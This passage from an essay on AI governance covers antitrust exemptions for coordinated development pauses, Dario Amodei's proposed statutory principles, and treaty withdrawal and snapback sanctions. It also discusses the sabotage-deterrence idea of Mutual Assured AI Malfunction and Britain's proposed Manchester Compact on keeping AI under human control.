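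The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which the administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that request safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

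Ferguson's suspicion is odd in one respect, because a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would ask for both, though a cartel would too. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion every six months on training their next model. If one stops for six months, it saves $10 billion but loses customers to the other four. If all five stop, each saves $10 billion and loses almost no customers, because no rival has a better model to sell. They would profit from the pause whether or not the danger was real. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". One of the Chamber's experts also pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them on safety grounds.

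An exemption could be narrow enough to remove most of the temptation. It could cover only limits on training and internal use, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a year unless an agency renewed it. The agency, not the companies, would decide when a pause began and ended, and could require the companies to spend the money they saved on safety research so that they wouldn't profit from a false alarm. Felstead also wants a narrow mechanism rather than a general exemption, but prefers the simpler solution of a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies wouldn't be conspiring by obeying the law.

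### Amodei's principles for a law

Amodei makes the case for a statute in terms of defection. Even if most frontier companies are careful, he writes, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises what he would put into law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
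2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
3. Embedded evaluators receive roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period for new models, prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The government moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

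The fifth principle would turn pacing from a deal between rivals into a legal duty. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, so the principle does not mean a halt. Congress would have to decide what to limit, and Kaplan's criticism of loss four days later suggests that Anthropic would oppose a law based on loss alone. A numerical limit written into a statute in 2027 could be out of date within months, so Congress would probably do better to state the aim and let an agency set the limit. The agency would depend on the first three principles for information.

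The second principle contains the strongest penalty. Amodei would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Blocking a model greatly reduces the gain from a breach, which a fine would have to outweigh. The power has to cover internal use because a developer can profit from a secret model by having it do research. The developer would still keep whatever it had already learned from the model, so the law would need fines as well.

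Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. That is reasonable, but a company could exploit a slow process to keep training. An order to stop training that took effect immediately, but lapsed unless the agency justified it within, for example, 14 days, would guard against both problems.

Governments can be slow to stop a company they are proud of. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, though American regulators were then strict enough to keep it grounded for 20 months. American officials might hesitate longer to stop an AI developer if they believed a Chinese rival was three months behind, and longer still if the armed forces depended on the developer's models.

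It would help if more than one party could punish a breach. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. A state such as California could then act even if the federal government did not. Lawsuits would do less to enforce the pacing rules themselves, because nobody could claim damages from a company that broke one without causing harm.

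OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, asks for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, applied only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems. Lehane wrote in September that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and urged it to act before adjourning. By the end of November, Stanton described AI legislation as largely stalled.

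Its prospects improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto anything they pass, though, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. The annual defence bill may be the easier route, since Congress overrode Trump's veto of one in January 2021. Chip controls have more momentum there than pacing does. Mowshowitz names three chip bills that Amodei wants passed, which would slow China without binding any American developer.

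### Leaving a treaty

A treaty would commit governments to enforce the same limits at home. In practice, the other members enforce a treaty against a government that breaks it, and their simplest penalty is to stop complying themselves. As in Gan's model, this deters cheating only if the threat to resume racing is credible.

Most arms treaties also let a member leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify the decision. North Korea used its years in the treaty to acquire nuclear technology, announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without breaking any rule, after giving six months' notice.

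For AI, the notice period for withdrawal should be at least as long as the other parties would need to restart their programmes. If restarting takes four months and the notice period is three, the country that leaves gets a month's head start. That country would have to remain under the treaty's limits and inspections until the notice period ends. If the period were very long, a government in a hurry would break the treaty instead of waiting, and a cautious one might never join. The treaty could also require a departing member to give back the benefits it received for joining, such as access to computing power, so that no country could collect them and then leave.

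### Sanctions that return by themselves

Punishing a state usually takes a new decision, which its allies can block. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem. The United Nations lifted its sanctions, but any party to the deal could report a serious breach, and the sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

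Britain, France and Germany triggered the Iran nuclear deal's snapback mechanism in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned a month later. No vote was needed to restore the sanctions, but states could still decline to enforce them, and Russia and China refused to recognise them as valid. The United States had also left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran then began to exceed them. A state will not value sanctions relief very highly if it expects the sanctions to return even when it complies.

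An AI treaty could apply the same idea to export controls. The United States would suspend some of its chip export controls while China kept to the limits, and the controls would return automatically if an agreed body reported a breach. China would get something for signing, and the penalty would take effect without any action by an American president. China would want similar protection, such as an automatic end to its own limits if Washington restored the controls when the body had not reported a Chinese breach.

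Denying a country chips is a slow punishment, because the chips it already has keep working. Suppose it owns a million and imports another 50,000 a month. Six months after a cutoff it has 23% fewer chips than it would have had, and after three years 64% fewer. That might deter a gradual build-up, but it would hardly deter a country that expected to win within six months. The owner of rented computing power can switch it off in minutes, so a follower that trained its models in the leader's data centres would be very easy to punish. This gives the follower a good reason to build its own.

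The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips and the machines that make them, so this penalty works mainly against China. China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries need. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, and within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend those controls and some American ones for a year. Each country's ability to hurt the other might help to hold a treaty together, but the episode also suggests that both would soon want a deal to lift the penalties.

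### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can already restrain one another without a treaty. They reasoned that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept that outcome. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. Since every leading state could do this, none could expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The three called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

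Here the punisher has a strong motive, because it would be acting to save itself. Whether it would act also depends on its chances. Let L be its loss if the rival succeeds, p the chance that the project would succeed, s the chance that an attack would stop it, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile when

s × p × L > C

If L = 100, C = 10, p = 0.3 and s = 0.5, then p × s × L is 15, which is more than C, so the state attacks. If the rival moves its computers underground and s falls to 0.2, the product is 6 and the state does not attack. Every state therefore has a reason to harden and scatter its data centres, and each one that succeeds weakens the deterrent. A state that sees a rival start this work also has a reason to attack before it is finished.

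The same calculation shows how an innocent project could be attacked. The attacker acts on its own estimate of p, and from outside, a large medical research cluster can look much like a bid for superintelligence. If inspections convinced the attacker that p was only 0.1, the left side would fall to 5 and it would not attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend greater transparency for this reason. They also want states to make clear how they would escalate, and to build data centres away from cities.

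The most serious objection is that sabotage may start the conflict it is meant to prevent. Under this doctrine, a state threatens to strike first, based on intelligence that may be wrong, against a country that may have nuclear weapons, whereas under nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Nobody knows which level of capability would provoke a first strike, so a state might reach it without realising.

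Past sabotage has delayed nuclear programmes but not ended them. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. A year's delay could matter more in AI than it did in those cases. But an AI developer can keep copies of its models and methods elsewhere, and would probably continue in secret, where inspectors couldn't reach it.

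Sabotage is most suitable as a last resort for enforcing a treaty that has already defined a breach and given inspectors time to confirm it. A threat to attack anyone who seems to be getting too far ahead is much more dangerous.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is leading the current diplomatic attempt at common rules. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

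None of these four subjects is a limit on speed, though a firm rule on human oversight could restrict full recursive self-improvement. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the compact would begin as a public promise by governments. The compact would also need Trump's consent, and eleven days earlier in Shenzhen he had spoken against global AI rules.

Governments have made this kind of promise costly to break before, without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, inspects countries against common standards and lists those that fall short, which makes banks and investors wary of them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that countries put on the list lost capital inflows worth 7.6% of GDP on average. Chip makers, cloud companies and insurers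 could use a similar list for AI to see which countries refuse inspections. It would put pressure on the smaller states where a developer might try to escape the limits, but much less on the United States or China.
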